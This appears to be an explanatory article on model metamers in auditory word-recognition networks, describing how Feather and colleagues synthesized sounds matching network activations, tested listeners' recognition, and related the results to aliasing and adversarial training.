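# Model metamers and adversarial robustness in auditory and speech networks

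## What is a model metamer, and what does it test?

A model metamer is a synthetic stimulus, usually a sound or an image, that a computational model represents almost exactly as it represents a natural one, although the two may differ greatly as physical signals. Researchers use model metamers to compare artificial neural networks with human perception. For example, they synthesize a sound that produces nearly the same internal response in a speech-recognition network as a recording of a spoken word, then play the synthetic sound to people. If the network is a good model of human speech recognition, people should still hear the word.

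The method comes from a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) introduced it in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) applied it to many more networks, including some they had trained to withstand adversarial perturbations. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to alter a network's decision while people notice little or nothing. A network that keeps its accuracy under such changes is adversarially robust.

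A digital recording stores a sound as a waveform, a list of numbers that give the air pressure at successive instants. In one part of their 2023 study, Feather and colleagues fed natural sounds to their auditory networks at 20,000 numbers per second, so a two-second clip was a list of 40,000 numbers. A neural network passes this list through a sequence of operations. A stage is a point in that sequence where an experimenter can read the numbers computed so far, which are called activations. The last stage of a word-recognition network holds a score for each word in its vocabulary, and the word with the highest score is the network's decision. Training adjusts the network's parameters, the constants inside its operations, until its decisions agree with the labels on a large set of recordings.

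An invariance is a change to the input that leaves a system's representation or judgement unchanged. Speech recognition needs many invariances, since a word stays the same when a different person says it or when the sentence's intonation changes. One hypothesis in neuroscience is that networks learn invariances through training that match those in the brain. Agreement between networks and people on ordinary recordings is weak evidence for this, because two systems can label every natural recording identically and still disagree on sounds that no one has recorded.

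Researchers knew of some mismatches between networks and people before the metamer studies. Added noise and small shifts of an image can change a network's decision when people's judgements hold steady, and adversarial perturbations have more dramatic effects. As Feather and colleagues point out, these findings concern only the network's final decision, so they do not show at which stage the mismatch arises. Finding them also required someone to suspect a particular weakness. An experimenter can make metamers for each stage in turn without such a suspicion.

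### From colour matching to networks

The idea of a metamer is much older than neural networks. James Clerk Maxwell ran colour-matching experiments in the 1850s, and W. D. Wright and J. Guild ran more in the late 1920s. In the later design, which Mobley describes in *Chromaticity*, a test light shines on one side of a partition and three adjustable lights, usually red, green and blue, shine on the other. The viewer adjusts the three until the two sides look identical, though the light on each side can be physically very different. Nineteenth-century scientists inferred from such matches that the eye has three types of detector for bright light, according to *Differences between deep neural networks and human perception* (MIT News, 2019). Much later recordings from the retina's three types of cone cell confirmed this. Wandell shows in *Freudenstadt Color* that the cone responses predict the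 matches quantitatively.

Feather (2020), in slides for a talk with the same title as the 2019 paper, wrote the eye's response to a light as r = Bx. Here x lists the light's energy at each wavelength, B contains the sensitivities of the three cone types, and r is the resulting set of three cone responses. Two lights x and x′ match when Bx = Bx′, or equivalently when B(x − x′) = 0, so the differences between metamers show what the eye discards. If x lists the energy at 31 wavelengths, for example, three equations constrain 31 quantities, which leaves 28 independent ways to change the light without changing r (as long as the energy at every wavelength stays at zero or above).

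Hearing and peripheral vision offer looser examples. Two swarms of insects can sound the same to a listener, even though their acoustic details differ, because the sounds have the same overall statistics. In peripheral vision, a letter that is easy to identify on its own becomes hard to identify when other letters flank it, an effect called crowding, which *Challenges to pooling models of crowding* illustrates. One explanation is that the visual system keeps only summary statistics of peripheral regions, and that these regions get larger with distance from the point of gaze. Jeremy Freeman and Eero Simoncelli built such a model in 2011 and used it to synthesize pictures with matching statistics. Viewers could not tell the synthetic pictures apart when each region's diameter was at most about half its distance from the point of gaze.

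That result was incomplete because viewers had only compared synthetic pictures with each other and had never seen the original photographs, as Wallis, Funke and colleagues (2019) noted in *Image content is more important than Bouma's Law for scene metamers*. Two patches of noise with the brightness and contrast of a photograph are hard to tell from each other but easy to tell from the photograph. When Wallis and colleagues included originals in a three-picture odd-one-out task, viewers picked the odd picture well above the one-in-three chance level at the scale in question. For pictures with buildings, faces and other clear structure, they estimated that the regions would have to shrink to about 0.22 of the distance. This matters for the later work on networks because it shows that a test of a model has to include a comparison with the natural stimulus.

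In colour science, researchers found stimuli that were equivalent for people and inferred the mechanism from them. The metamer studies at MIT kept the natural stimulus as the reference but swapped the roles of person and model, creating stimuli that were equivalent at a chosen stage of a network and having people judge them. Because a network's mechanism is open to inspection, an experimenter can start from noise and adjust it until the activations it produces at that stage match those produced by the reference sound. Nobody can yet do this with a person, since it would require access to the parameters and responses of a brain.

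### Why a match at one stage carries forward

For example, a stage that takes inputs (a, b) and computes only a + b gives an activation of 3 for both (2, 1) and (0, 3). The next stage receives only this 3, so its result is the same for both inputs, whether it doubles the number, compares it with a threshold or turns it into a score for a word. The two inputs are metamers at the summing stage and at every stage after it.

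The same argument covers any feedforward network, where information passes only from earlier to later stages. If f(x) is the activations at some stage and g is the operation that follows, the next stage computes g(f(x)). Two inputs with f(x) = f(x′) therefore also have g(f(x)) = g(f(x′)), and the same reasoning applies at each later stage, up to the final decision. The argument does not apply to stages before the matched one, which will usually respond differently to different inputs such as (2, 1) and (0, 3).

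Invariance can therefore grow along a network but cannot shrink. We can add a second stage to the example that outputs 1 if the sum exceeds 2 and 0 otherwise. At the summing stage, the metamers of (2, 1) are the pairs that add up to 3. At the second stage, they are all the pairs that add up to more than 2, which include the earlier metamers and new ones such as (5, 5). In many real networks, the early stages discard little, so their metamers closely resemble the reference, while late stages have a much larger and more varied set of metamers. A word recognizer needs some invariance because it must recognize the same word in many voices, but invariance becomes a problem if the network discards differences that people rely on.

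Two conditions apply in practice. First, in a network with branches, no side path may carry information around the stage being matched. If a side path carried the value of *a* past the summing stage, later activations could differ between (2, 1) and (0, 3). Feather and colleagues therefore made metamers only at stages where all branches come together again. Second, the activations must match closely enough. A synthesized sound never matches the reference's activations exactly, and a later operation might magnify the small difference, so the researchers also checked that the network gave the metamer and the reference the same label.

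### Four sets of stimuli

The 2023 study uses four sets of stimuli to explain the logic of the test. Suppose the reference is a recording of the word "bird".

| | Same class as the reference | Equivalent to the reference |
|---|---|---|
| People | Every sound in which listeners hear "bird" | Human metamers: sounds that listeners cannot tell from the recording |
| Network | Every sound that the network labels "bird" | Model metamers: sounds with the same activations as the recording at a chosen stage |

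In each row, the right-hand set lies inside the left-hand one. If people cannot tell two sounds apart, they will put them in the same class, and if a network has the same activations for two sounds at one stage, it will give them the same final label. Sets in different rows need not be nested in this way.

An adversarial example is a human metamer: people notice no difference from the original, but the network gives it a different label. The network therefore lacks an invariance that people have. An unrecognizable model metamer is the reverse. It produces the same activations in the network as the original, but people no longer hear "bird", so the network has an invariance that people lack.

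The small example above can show both an adversarial example and an unrecognizable metamer. Suppose a person perceives only a and answers "yes" when a is greater than 1, while the network computes a + b and outputs "yes" when the sum is greater than 2.9. For the reference (2, 1), both give "yes". Changing the reference to (2, 0.8) produces an adversarial example, because the person notices no change but the sum drops to 2.8 and the network's output switches to "no". Changing the reference to (0, 3) instead produces an unrecognizable metamer, because the network's activation stays at 3 but the person now answers "no".

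Lowering the network's threshold from 2.9 to 2 lets b fall from 1 almost to 0 before the network changes its answer, so the network is more robust around this reference. But (0, 3) still produces a 3 and the person still rejects it, so that mismatch remains. Perfect adversarial robustness would place every human metamer inside the network's class. This condition neither implies nor follows from passing the metamer test, which requires every model metamer to lie inside the human class.

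The effect of adversarial training on metamers was therefore an open question. In adversarial training, an algorithm searches for small perturbations that push the network away from the correct label, and the network then learns from the perturbed inputs with their original labels. This directly teaches the network to tolerate changes that people tolerate, but Feather and colleagues saw no obvious reason in advance why it should also remove invariances that people do not share.

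### Recognition as the criterion

The classical test for a metamer is whether people can tell two stimuli apart. Josh McDermott, who leads the MIT laboratory, described the network test similarly, telling MIT News that if a good model treats two sounds as the same, a human listener should too. The experiments used a more lenient criterion. Listeners heard one sound and named the word in it, and the metamer passed if they named the word in the reference sound.

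A person comparing two sounds can use any difference between them, such as the speaker's voice or a faint hiss. A network that has learned only to recognize words may rightly discard the voice, so its metamers could differ from the reference in ways that any listener would notice. It would then fail the classical test even if it had captured human word recognition perfectly. Asking listeners to name the word restricts the comparison to the task that people and the network share. An anonymous reviewer of the first paper, in comments that NeurIPS (2019) made public, observed that this was looser than the original metamer test but still considered it a useful tool.

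Because the recognition test is lenient, failing it is stronger evidence against a network. Listeners who cannot recognize a metamer as "bird" can certainly distinguish it from a clear recording of "bird", so a network that fails the recognition test would also fail the classical one. But a network that passes the recognition test could still fail the classical one. A metamer can pass because it sounds just like the reference, which is typical of early stages, or because it contains a recognizable word despite sounding quite different, and recognition scores alone do not show which.

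Passing the test therefore proves little. A model that copied its input would pass perfectly, because only the original recording would produce the same activations, but it would explain nothing about hearing. A model can also pass without having all the invariances that people have. Feather and colleagues accordingly called recognizability a necessary condition in the 2019 paper, and the 2023 study presents the test as a complement to other measures, such as how well a network predicts brain responses.

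Failure is more informative. It rules the model out as a sufficient account of the recognition behaviour in question, but it does not show that the brain lacks the model's representations. For example, there is considerable evidence that human hearing uses sound statistics averaged over time, as with the insect swarms. Yet speech metamers that match only such statistics are not recognizable, so the brain must use additional information to recognize words.

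Another NeurIPS reviewer doubted that failure showed even this much, arguing that human perception serves many purposes and that there is no reason to expect a network with a single task to produce metamers that people recognize. The recognition criterion partly addresses this objection, because listeners perform the same task as the network, though they do so with a hearing system shaped by many other demands. That difference might explain a failure, but it doesn't seem to be a reason to disregard one.

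The same reviewer raised the harder question of whether other people would recognize a sound synthesized to match the activity in one person's brain. Every recognition system may have invariances of its own, in which case unrecognizable metamers would not distinguish networks from people. Feather and colleagues concede that they cannot test this directly. Their main counterargument is that several changes to training and architecture substantially reduced the invariances peculiar to individual networks, so recognition does not inevitably produce them. This is reasonable evidence about what networks can do without, but the extent of such individual invariances in human listeners remains unmeasured.

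## How are auditory metamers made and played to listeners?

In their 2023 study, Feather and colleagues worked mainly with two word-recognition networks, CochResNet50 and CochCNN9. Each converts a two-second waveform to a cochleagram, a time-frequency representation of sound computed with filters modelled on the human ear. A convolutional network then turns the cochleagram into a score for each word. The conversion to a cochleagram is fixed, so training adjusts only the convolutional network.

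### From waveform to cochleagram

The conversion has four operations. First, the waveform passes through a bank of 211 filters, each of which keeps only the part of the sound near one frequency. The filters' centre frequencies run from 50 to 10,000 hertz. They are spaced according to a standard measure of the ear's frequency resolution, which is finer at low frequencies, so the filters are closer together there.

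Each filter outputs a rapid oscillation whose strength rises and falls more slowly. The second operation keeps this slower curve, called the envelope, and discards the oscillation. The third raises the envelope to the power of 0.3, which imitates compression in the inner ear by turning a thousandfold increase in amplitude into about an eightfold one. The last operation smooths each envelope and keeps 200 values per second. A two-second clip yields 390 values instead of 400 because the smoothing filter spans about 50 milliseconds and the researchers did not pad the ends of the clip.

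A cochleagram therefore contains 211 × 390 = 82,290 numbers, about twice the 40,000 in the waveform, and many arrays of that size do not correspond to any sound. Because a metamer has to be a sound that listeners can hear, the synthesis changes the waveform and recomputes the cochleagram each time. This is possible because all four operations are differentiable, meaning a computer can calculate how a small change to any value in the waveform would alter every number computed from it.

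### The two networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over its input and computes a weighted sum at each position. In CochCNN9, the first convolution has 96 filters, each covering 7 frequency channels and 14 time points (70 milliseconds), and training sets their weights. A ReLU function then sets every negative sum to zero. Pooling takes the largest or the average value in a neighbourhood, which makes the result less sensitive to small shifts in time or frequency. After five convolutions, the network combines everything into 4,096 numbers and then into 794 scores, one for each of 793 words and one for "null", meaning no speech. CochCNN9 adapts a similar architecture that Kell and colleagues found through an automated search in 2018.

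CochResNet50 is much deeper and applies ResNet50, a design from image recognition, to the cochleagram. Most of its convolutions are in blocks that add their input to their output, which creates the side paths that limit where researchers can match activations. Near the end, the network averages each of 2,048 features over all frequencies and times.

The table lists the stages at which Feather and colleagues made metamers, with the names they use and the number of activations at each.

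| CochCNN9 stage | Activations | CochResNet50 stage | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| cochleagram | 82,290 | cochleagram | 82,290 |
| relu0 | 886,080 | conv1_relu1 | 1,322,880 |
| relu1 | 152,064 | layer1 | 1,329,664 |
| relu2 | 78,336 | layer2 | 677,376 |
| relu3 | 156,672 | layer3 | 358,400 |
| relu4 | 78,336 | layer4 | 186,368 |
| avgpool | 23,040 | avgpool | 2,048 |
| relufc | 4,096 | final | 794 |
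| final | 794 | | |

These numbers show roughly how freely a metamer can vary. At the final stage, 794 equations constrain 40,000 waveform values. By the same counting as for coloured lights, that leaves at least 39,206 independent ways to change the waveform slightly without changing the scores. At the early stages, the activations outnumber the waveform values many times over, and matching them usually fixes the sound closely. The count is only a minimum, because a ReLU or a pooling operation can discard differences at a stage of any size.

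### The training task

Both networks learned to identify the word in the middle of a two-second clip. The clips came from the Word-Speaker-Noise dataset, which the laboratory had built for the 2019 study from recordings of people reading the *Wall Street Journal* and Wikipedia articles. The training set has 230,356 clips, covering 793 words and 432 speakers, and the test set has another 40,650 clips. Every word is at least four letters long and has between 200 and 2,000 examples.

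Feather and colleagues tried to stop the networks from using the speaker's voice as a shortcut. Each word had to occur in at least 50 voices, and no single speaker could supply more than a quarter of its examples. During training, they mixed most clips with a random excerpt from a YouTube soundtrack, after removing excerpts labelled as speech or whispering. The speech ranged from 10 decibels (dB) weaker than the background to 10 dB stronger. A network that does well on this task has to ignore many differences in voice and background that listeners can also ignore to a considerable degree.

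After 150 passes through the training clips, CochResNet50 identified the correct word in 86.8% of the test clips and CochCNN9 in 66.7%. The test clips also had background sounds, whereas the reference sounds for the metamers were clean speech.

### Turning noise into a metamer

Ordinary training holds the sounds fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Metamer synthesis does the opposite. The procedure that Feather and colleagues used in 2023 runs as follows:

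1. Feed the reference sound to the network and record its activations at the chosen stage, A.
2. Generate very faint white noise of the same length, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10⁻⁷.
3. Feed this sound to the network, record its activations at the same stage, A′, and compute the loss ||A − A′|| / ||A||. The bars stand for the square root of the sum of squares, so the loss is the size of the mismatch relative to the size of the target.
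4. Calculate how the loss would change with each of the 40,000 waveform values, and move the whole waveform a small step in the direction that reduces it. This is gradient descent.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until 24,000 steps are complete.

The starting noise is about a million times weaker in amplitude than the speech in the training set, which had an average (root-mean-square) amplitude of 0.1, so nearly everything audible in the finished sound comes from gradient descent. The researchers chose white noise so that the search would not start closer to one word than another. They also left out any term that rewards natural-sounding results, because they wanted to find out what the network alone requires.

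A limit on the step size keeps the search stable. At first, each step can have an L2 norm (the same square root of a sum of squares) of at most 1. This limit halves after every 3,000 steps, reaching 1/128 for the last 3,000 of the 24,000 steps. A two-second waveform with an amplitude of 0.1 has a norm of 0.1 × √40,000 = 20, so an early step can be up to 1/20 the size of a typical speech waveform, and the last steps are at most about 1/2,500 of its size.

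The researchers had to modify the gradient calculation at stages that end in a ReLU. Suppose the reference produces an activation of 2 at some unit, while the noise produces −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Changing −1 to −0.9 still gives 0, so the gradient is zero despite the large mismatch and provides no direction for the search. Faint noise leaves many units in this state. The researchers therefore calculated the gradient as if the matched ReLU passed negative values through unchanged, which pushes the −1 upwards until it becomes positive. The activations still came from the ordinary ReLU, and every other ReLU in the network kept its true gradient.

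A reviewer of the 2019 paper by Feather and colleagues asked why they did not match the values before the ReLU. That would avoid the flat gradient but set a stricter test. The ReLU turns both −1 and −5 into 0, so a metamer matched before it would have to reproduce a difference that no later stage receives.

The 2019 method was broadly similar. It also started from white noise, but ran for 15,000 iterations with Adam, an optimizer that adjusts the step size for each input value based on recent gradients.

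### When a match is good enough

Because no match is exact, the researchers needed a rule for which sounds to keep. The 2023 study applied two criteria.

The match first had to be better than chance. Feather and colleagues drew 1,000,000 random pairs of natural sounds from the training data and measured how similar the activations of each pair were at the stage in question. A metamer had to fall outside this distribution on three measures: the Pearson correlation (squared), the Spearman correlation, which compares only the rank order of the activations, and the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). With x for the reference's activations and y for the metamer's, the last of these is

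SNR = 10 log₁₀ [ Σx² / Σ(x − y)² ] dB.

The SNR is the synthesis loss on a logarithmic scale. A loss of 0.1 means that the squared error is one hundredth of the squared signal, which gives an SNR of 20 dB, and a loss of 0.01 gives 40 dB. The SNR and the correlations complement each other. If every activation of the metamer were exactly twice that of the reference, both correlations would be perfect, but the SNR would be 0 dB.

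Matching better than random pairs is a fairly demanding test at late stages. With 793 words, more than 1,200 of a million randomly drawn pairs of speech clips should share a word by chance, and two recordings of the same word should produce similar activations near the end of a good word recognizer. A late-stage metamer has to match its reference more closely than these same-word pairs match each other.

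The second criterion was that the network, choosing from all 794 labels, had to give the metamer the same label as the reference. Very few sounds passed the first criterion but failed this one, and the researchers suggest that later studies could omit it.

### The listening experiment

The reference sounds were 400 two-second clips from the test set, each with a different word at its midpoint. Feather and colleagues excluded clips that were much quieter at the beginning or end than overall, so that listeners could hear where each clip started and stopped and thus locate its middle. They made a metamer of every clip for every stage of every network they wanted to test.

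Each listener heard only one version of each clip, either the natural recording or a single metamer, so that a clear version could not reveal the word in an unclear one. After each clip, the listener typed the word they had heard in the middle of it. The program suggested matching words from the list of 793 as they typed, and accepted only words on the list. A random guess would be right about 0.13% of the time. The researchers also gave each listener's set of metamers to the network that had generated them, to compare person and network on the same sounds.

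The study had six auditory experiments with 20 listeners each, 120 in all. One compared the two networks after ordinary training, one tested a hand-built model of hearing, and the other four examined adversarially trained versions of CochResNet50 and CochCNN9. Each listener's 400 clips were divided among many conditions, so there were few trials in each. The experiment on ordinary training had 18 conditions (17 network stages plus natural speech), with about 22 clips per listener in each. The largest experiment had 49 conditions and about 8 clips per listener in each, so getting one more word right raised a listener's score in a condition by about 12 percentage points. The average over 20 listeners is much steadier because it is based on roughly 160 responses. A pilot with 14 listeners had suggested that 12 would be enough to detect the smallest difference of interest.

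The listeners took part online through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, where nobody could check their equipment or attention directly. The researchers replaced that supervision with a series of screens:

- Of 377 people who began, 224 passed a six-trial test for headphones, with at least five correct answers.
- After ten practice trials with natural speech, 154 of these passed a 12-trial demonstration that mixed natural speech and metamers, and went on to the main experiment. The pass mark was five, the lowest score among 16 people who had heard the same sounds in the laboratory.
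- The main experiment included 16 catch trials, each consisting of a single clearly spoken word. Eight people got more than one of them wrong, and the researchers excluded them.
- Another 23 people left early and 3 reported hearing loss, which left 120.

Fewer than a third of those who began were in the final sample. This selection probably favours the networks, if it matters at all, because the demonstration removed people who did badly on a set of sounds that included metamers. The remaining listeners recognized natural speech about as well as the laboratory listeners in 2019, who named 86% of the words correctly. Inattention or poor headphones are therefore unlikely to explain much of any failure to recognize metamers, particularly since the same people heard the natural clips and the metamers in random order.

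### Could poor matches explain unrecognizable metamers?

Another reviewer of the 2019 paper by Feather and colleagues raised a more serious objection, arguing that its stimuli were not really metamers because their activations were "sometimes only .9 correlated" with those of the reference. A perfect match always exists, because the reference sound matches itself, so any shortfall comes from the optimization. The reviewer also noted that the optimization seemed to be harder at deeper stages. Metamers from deeper stages are also harder to recognize, so some of that effect might come from imperfect optimization and not from the network.

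A correlation of 0.9 leaves a considerable mismatch. If it is a Pearson correlation, 19% of the variance in the reference's activations remains unexplained, which corresponds to an SNR of about 7 dB even after the best possible rescaling. A correlation of 0.99 would correspond to about 17 dB. The researchers responded that earlier papers had not reported how closely their synthetic stimuli matched and might well have had the same problem. The reviewer accepted this and no longer argued for rejection. The comparison is a fair reason not to single out this paper, but it does not settle whether poor matches affected the results.

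The 2023 study provides better evidence. Besides the two acceptance criteria, Feather and colleagues report that the matches were generally good, with correlations close to 1. They illustrate this with the first and last stages of CochCNN9, where the metamers' correlations lie far outside the distribution for random pairs. For their image networks, they also report that the remaining variation in match quality did not predict which metamers people could recognize. If poor optimization made metamers unrecognizable, closer matches should have been easier to recognize. Because this check was reported for images, it supports the conclusion about sound only by analogy.

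Feather and colleagues compared two optimizers, step-limited gradient descent and Adam, by making metamers of 256 photographs with a ResNet50 image network. They ran each optimizer for 15,000 steps. The two sets of metamers looked different, but ten people in the laboratory recognized them about equally well, and late-stage metamers were unrecognizable with both optimizers. The choice of optimizer is therefore unlikely to have determined the 2019 results, although ten viewers and one network are limited evidence against a difference.

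The objection is also doubtful because even an imperfect match can reveal a mismatch with human hearing. If a metamer sounds nothing like the reference but their activations differ by only 1%, the network barely responds to a change that is enormous for a listener. This argument fails only if later stages make heavy use of the remaining 1%. For example, suppose a stage turns an input (a, b) into the pair (a, 0.01b). The inputs (2, 1) and (2, 0) then give (2, 0.01) and (2, 0), a match of about 46 dB, yet a later stage could multiply the second number by 100 and recover *b* completely. Requiring the network to give both sounds the same label guards against this where it would affect the decision. These points together make it unlikely that poor matching explains the 2023 results, but the weakest matches of 2019 deserve more caution.

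### Which metamers does the search find?

Each reference sound has a vast number of metamers at a late model stage, and the search returns one of them. Even if that metamer matches perfectly, gradient descent is not guaranteed to sample the set evenly.

The example from the previous section shows how this could matter. A network computes a + b, the reference is (2, 1), and a person perceives only *a* and answers "yes" when it is greater than 1. Starting near (0, 0), gradient descent raises both numbers at the same rate, because both reduce the loss equally, and stops near (1.5, 1.5), which the person accepts. A second network computes a + 2b, which is 4 for the same reference. Raising *b* now reduces the loss twice as fast as raising *a*, so *b* grows twice as fast and the search stops near (0.8, 1.6), which the person rejects. Both networks have metamers that the person would reject, such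 as (0, 3) for the first and (0, 2) for the second, so the first looks better only because of where the search stopped.

A network that shared human invariances would have no unrecognizable metamers, so uneven sampling cannot account for finding one. It could, however, make one network's problem look larger or smaller than another's. Feather and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, adding that they know of no reason to think it happened and no obvious way to rule it out. The search for metamers does behave differently in different models. Their hand-built hearing model needed a special schedule that matched its slowest and broadest patterns first and added finer ones every 400 steps. CochResNet50 and CochCNN9 used the standard procedure throughout, but adversarial training changes how a network responds to small changes in its input, and gradient descent follows those responses. A comparison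 of recognition scores before and after adversarial training is therefore more vulnerable to uneven sampling than the finding that a given network has unrecognizable metamers.

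## Can listeners recognize metamers from ordinarily trained networks?

Listeners recognize metamers from the early stages of ordinarily trained networks, but not those from the latest stages. Feather and colleagues first showed this for sound in 2019 and found it again in 2023 with CochResNet50 and CochCNN9. The 2019 experiment had slightly fewer listeners, but it compared versions of one network that differed in training or pooling, so it provides more evidence about which features of a network affect whether listeners recognize its metamers.

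### The five networks of 2019

Sixteen people listened in the laboratory to sounds based on 295 speech excerpts. As in the later study, they named the word in the middle of each clip. They chose from 587 possible answers, so a random guess would be right about 0.17% of the time.

The metamers came from five networks. One was an ordinary word recognizer. The other four shared a design that reduces aliasing, a distortion that can arise when a network downsamples its activations. One of these four was left untrained, with random weights. Another learned to recognize words, and a third learned to label the sounds in AudioSet, a large collection of YouTube soundtracks with categories such as music, animals and vehicles. The last learned both tasks. Comparing the two networks trained only on words shows the effect of aliasing, and comparing the four reduced-aliasing networks shows the effect of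 training.

The researchers accepted metamers by much the same two criteria as in 2023, but measured the match only by rank correlation. They preferred the comparison with random pairs to a fixed cutoff because unrelated sounds can produce quite similar activations at some stages. With a cutoff of 0.9, for example, they might have accepted a pair that matched no better than random pairs do. They found the comparison crucial for untrained networks.

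Listeners could recognize metamers from early stages but not from the deepest ones. Reducing aliasing made metamers more recognizable overall. The gain must have come mainly at the intermediate stages, because the early metamers were already recognizable and the deepest ones remained unrecognizable.

A reviewer of the paper by Feather and colleagues thought the results for the early and final stages were predictable, because early stages lose little information and earlier work had shown that a patch of noise can produce almost any set of final scores. The reviewer was still interested in where recognition breaks down and whether there is a range in between. The aliasing result helps with this question by showing that the breakdown need not happen at a fixed depth.

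The researchers' reply to the reviewers also gives evidence on whether poor matches explain the failure. The final scores were among the easiest activations to match, with a median rank correlation above 0.99, yet metamers from that stage were unrecognizable for every network they tested. Metamers from other stages reproduced the final scores about as closely, so later stages did not magnify the remaining mismatch enough to change the order of the scores much. This makes the imperfect matches of 2019 less worrying than a correlation of 0.9 at one stage might suggest.

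### How aliasing produces unrecognizable metamers

Networks usually downsample from stage to stage, reducing the number of activations by keeping only some of the values along time and frequency. This causes problems if the values vary quickly.

Suppose a network stage receives the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 and keeps every second value. The result is 1, 1, 1, the same as for a steady sequence of ones. If the alternating sequence starts one step later, the result is 0, 0, 0, the same as for silence. Aliasing has turned rapid variation into a false steady level that depends on a one-step shift in time. Pooling that takes the larger value of each pair does not solve the problem, because it also gives 1, 1, 1 for both the alternating and the steady sequence.

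According to the sampling theorem, regularly spaced values can represent variation only up to half the rate at which they occur. A cochleagram with 200 values per second can represent variation up to 100 hertz. If a network keeps every second value, leaving 100 per second, the limit falls to 50 hertz, and a flutter at 96 hertz reappears as a variation at 4 hertz (100 − 96). That is close to the rate of syllables in speech, so later stages could respond to a fast flutter as they would to the rhythm of a word.

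The remedy is to smooth the values before discarding any. The reduced-aliasing networks did this with weighted-average pooling, in which nearby values count more than distant ones. For example, a stage could replace each value with half of itself plus a quarter of each neighbour. Away from the ends, the alternating sequence then becomes ½, ½, ½, whichever value it starts with. The steady sequence remains 1, 1, 1, so the two are no longer metamers.

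This probably matters so much for synthesis because the search starts from white noise, which is full of rapid variation. If a stage cannot distinguish rapid variation from slow variation, gradient descent can substitute one for the other and match the reference's activations without removing the noise. The finished sound may then still be mostly noise to a listener.

Smoothing also creates an invariance, since the alternating sequence now gives the same result as a steady ½. But it removes the fast variation instead of letting it appear as slower variation. Feather and colleagues connect the benefit to the idea that biological sensory systems also avoid aliasing, and they found a similar gain at the intermediate stages of an image network. Smoothing does not remove any other invariances a network learns, which may be why the deepest stages did not improve.

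### Why the untrained network did well

The untrained network's metamers stayed recognizable through its convolutional stages. Its weights are random, and random sums preserve information well.

If a stage receives (a, b) and computes a + b and a − b, the input (2, 1) gives 3 and 1. No other input gives this pair, so the only metamer of (2, 1) is itself. A ReLU discards negative sums, but if a stage computes many random sums, roughly half will be positive for any given input, and those can be enough to determine the input.

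A trained network of the same design has as many activations, so the count alone cannot explain why its metamers are harder to recognize. They are probably harder because training moves the weights towards sums that help to separate words and away from sums that respond to anything else. Suppose training changes the second sum from a − b to a + 1.01b. The input (2, 1) now gives 3 and 3.01, while (0, 3) gives 3 and 3.03. The mismatch is about half a percent, so (0, 3) could easily pass as a metamer of (2, 1), even though a person who perceives only *a* would find them completely different. This explanation is inferred from how such networks work, since the experiment measured only what listeners recognized.

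Listeners can recognize metamers from the untrained network's convolutional stages because those stages discard very little of the input. Metamers from a model that copied its input would be recognizable too. The untrained network is still a poor model of hearing because it cannot recognize words. High recognizability is therefore evidence that a network is a good model of hearing only if the network also performs its task.

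Listeners could recognize metamers from the untrained network's convolutional stages. This control suggests that convolution, ReLUs and the search from white noise are not enough to make metamers unrecognizable, and that a good part of the mismatch comes from what networks learn.

### The 2023 result for CochResNet50 and CochCNN9

In a 2023 study, 20 listeners heard metamers from both standard-trained networks. They were much worse at recognizing metamers from each network's late stages than from its earlier ones. The networks still recognized their own metamers well, as the acceptance criteria ensured.

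Feather and colleagues compared each listener's answers with the network's answers to the same sounds. They tested for an overall difference between listeners and network, and for an interaction, meaning that the difference changed from stage to stage. They shuffled the labels in their data 10,000 times to see how large these effects would be by chance. For both networks, both effects were larger in the real data than in any shuffle (P < 0.0001).

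The late-stage metamers sounded like noise, and their cochleagrams looked like noise too. CochResNet50 recognizes words much better than the other network, but listeners also failed to recognize its late-stage metamers. Better performance on natural speech was therefore not enough to give a network human invariances. Predicting brain activity well was not enough either, since networks of this kind were then the best available predictors of responses in the human auditory cortex.

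The researchers also compared match quality with recognizability across 127 stages of auditory networks, including adversarially trained ones. Match quality predicted human recognition weakly or not at all. At every stage, the metamers reproduced the final activations with an average rank correlation above 0.99. This is evidence, for sound as well as images, that poor matching doesn't explain why people fail to recognize metamers.

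The task's scoring is all or nothing, so low scores could understate how much speech information the metamers preserve. A listener who hears "burn" instead of "bird" has recovered most of the word but gets the same score as one who hears only hiss.

Second, listeners can use the words before and after the target in a natural clip as context. The network only has to identify the middle word, so it may discard the others. A metamer could then contain a clear "bird" surrounded by noise, which some listeners would find harder to identify than the same word in a sentence. This might lower listeners' scores by a few points even if the network were an excellent model of word recognition. But it could hardly explain metamers that sound like noise throughout, and listeners identified single words almost perfectly in the catch trials.

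### A model of hearing without learned filters

The 2023 study also included a classical model of the auditory cortex, a spectrotemporal filterbank, whose filters are designed by researchers rather than learned. The model applies these filters to a cochleagram. Each filter responds to energy that rises and falls at a particular rate over time and with a particular spacing across frequency. One filter might respond strongly to a rapid upward glide in pitch, and another to the slow rhythm of syllables. The last stage averages the power of each filter's response over the whole clip.

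Another 20 listeners heard metamers from this model, based on 200 of the 400 speech clips. Because the model does not classify words, Feather and colleagues trained a separate classifier on its output to check whether each metamer received the same label as its reference. Listeners fully recognized the metamers from the first two stages, which sounded much like the original recordings, but could not recognize those from the final averages.

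The cause in this case is fairly clear. Averaging a filter's power over a clip removes the order of events, and words depend on that order. For example, power values of 4, 0 and 2 in successive parts of the clip have the same average as 0, 2 and 4.

The filterbank also produces unrecognizable metamers, so they are not unique to deep learning. Like the untrained network's, its speech metamers remain recognizable as long as the model keeps nearly all the information in the sound.

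### Is it unfair to test a network trained on one task?

One reviewer of the 2019 paper by Feather and colleagues objected to judging single-task networks by human perception. The reviewer suggested that, for images, a fairer comparison might involve only the brain's pathway for object recognition, but accepted that no such experiment was feasible. The reviewer also pointed out that a model can be useful without matching perception exactly.

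In their reply, the researchers agreed that training on a single task limits a model, but still argued that its metamers should at least be recognizable on that task. They also accepted that what they called a failure may not matter for every use of a model.

This reply only partly answers the objection, because learning other tasks might change how a system recognizes words. If a faint pattern of noise happened to accompany the word "bird" in the training recordings, a word recognizer could rely on it without performing worse. But relying on it might impair a hearing system that also had to interpret wind, rain and footsteps.

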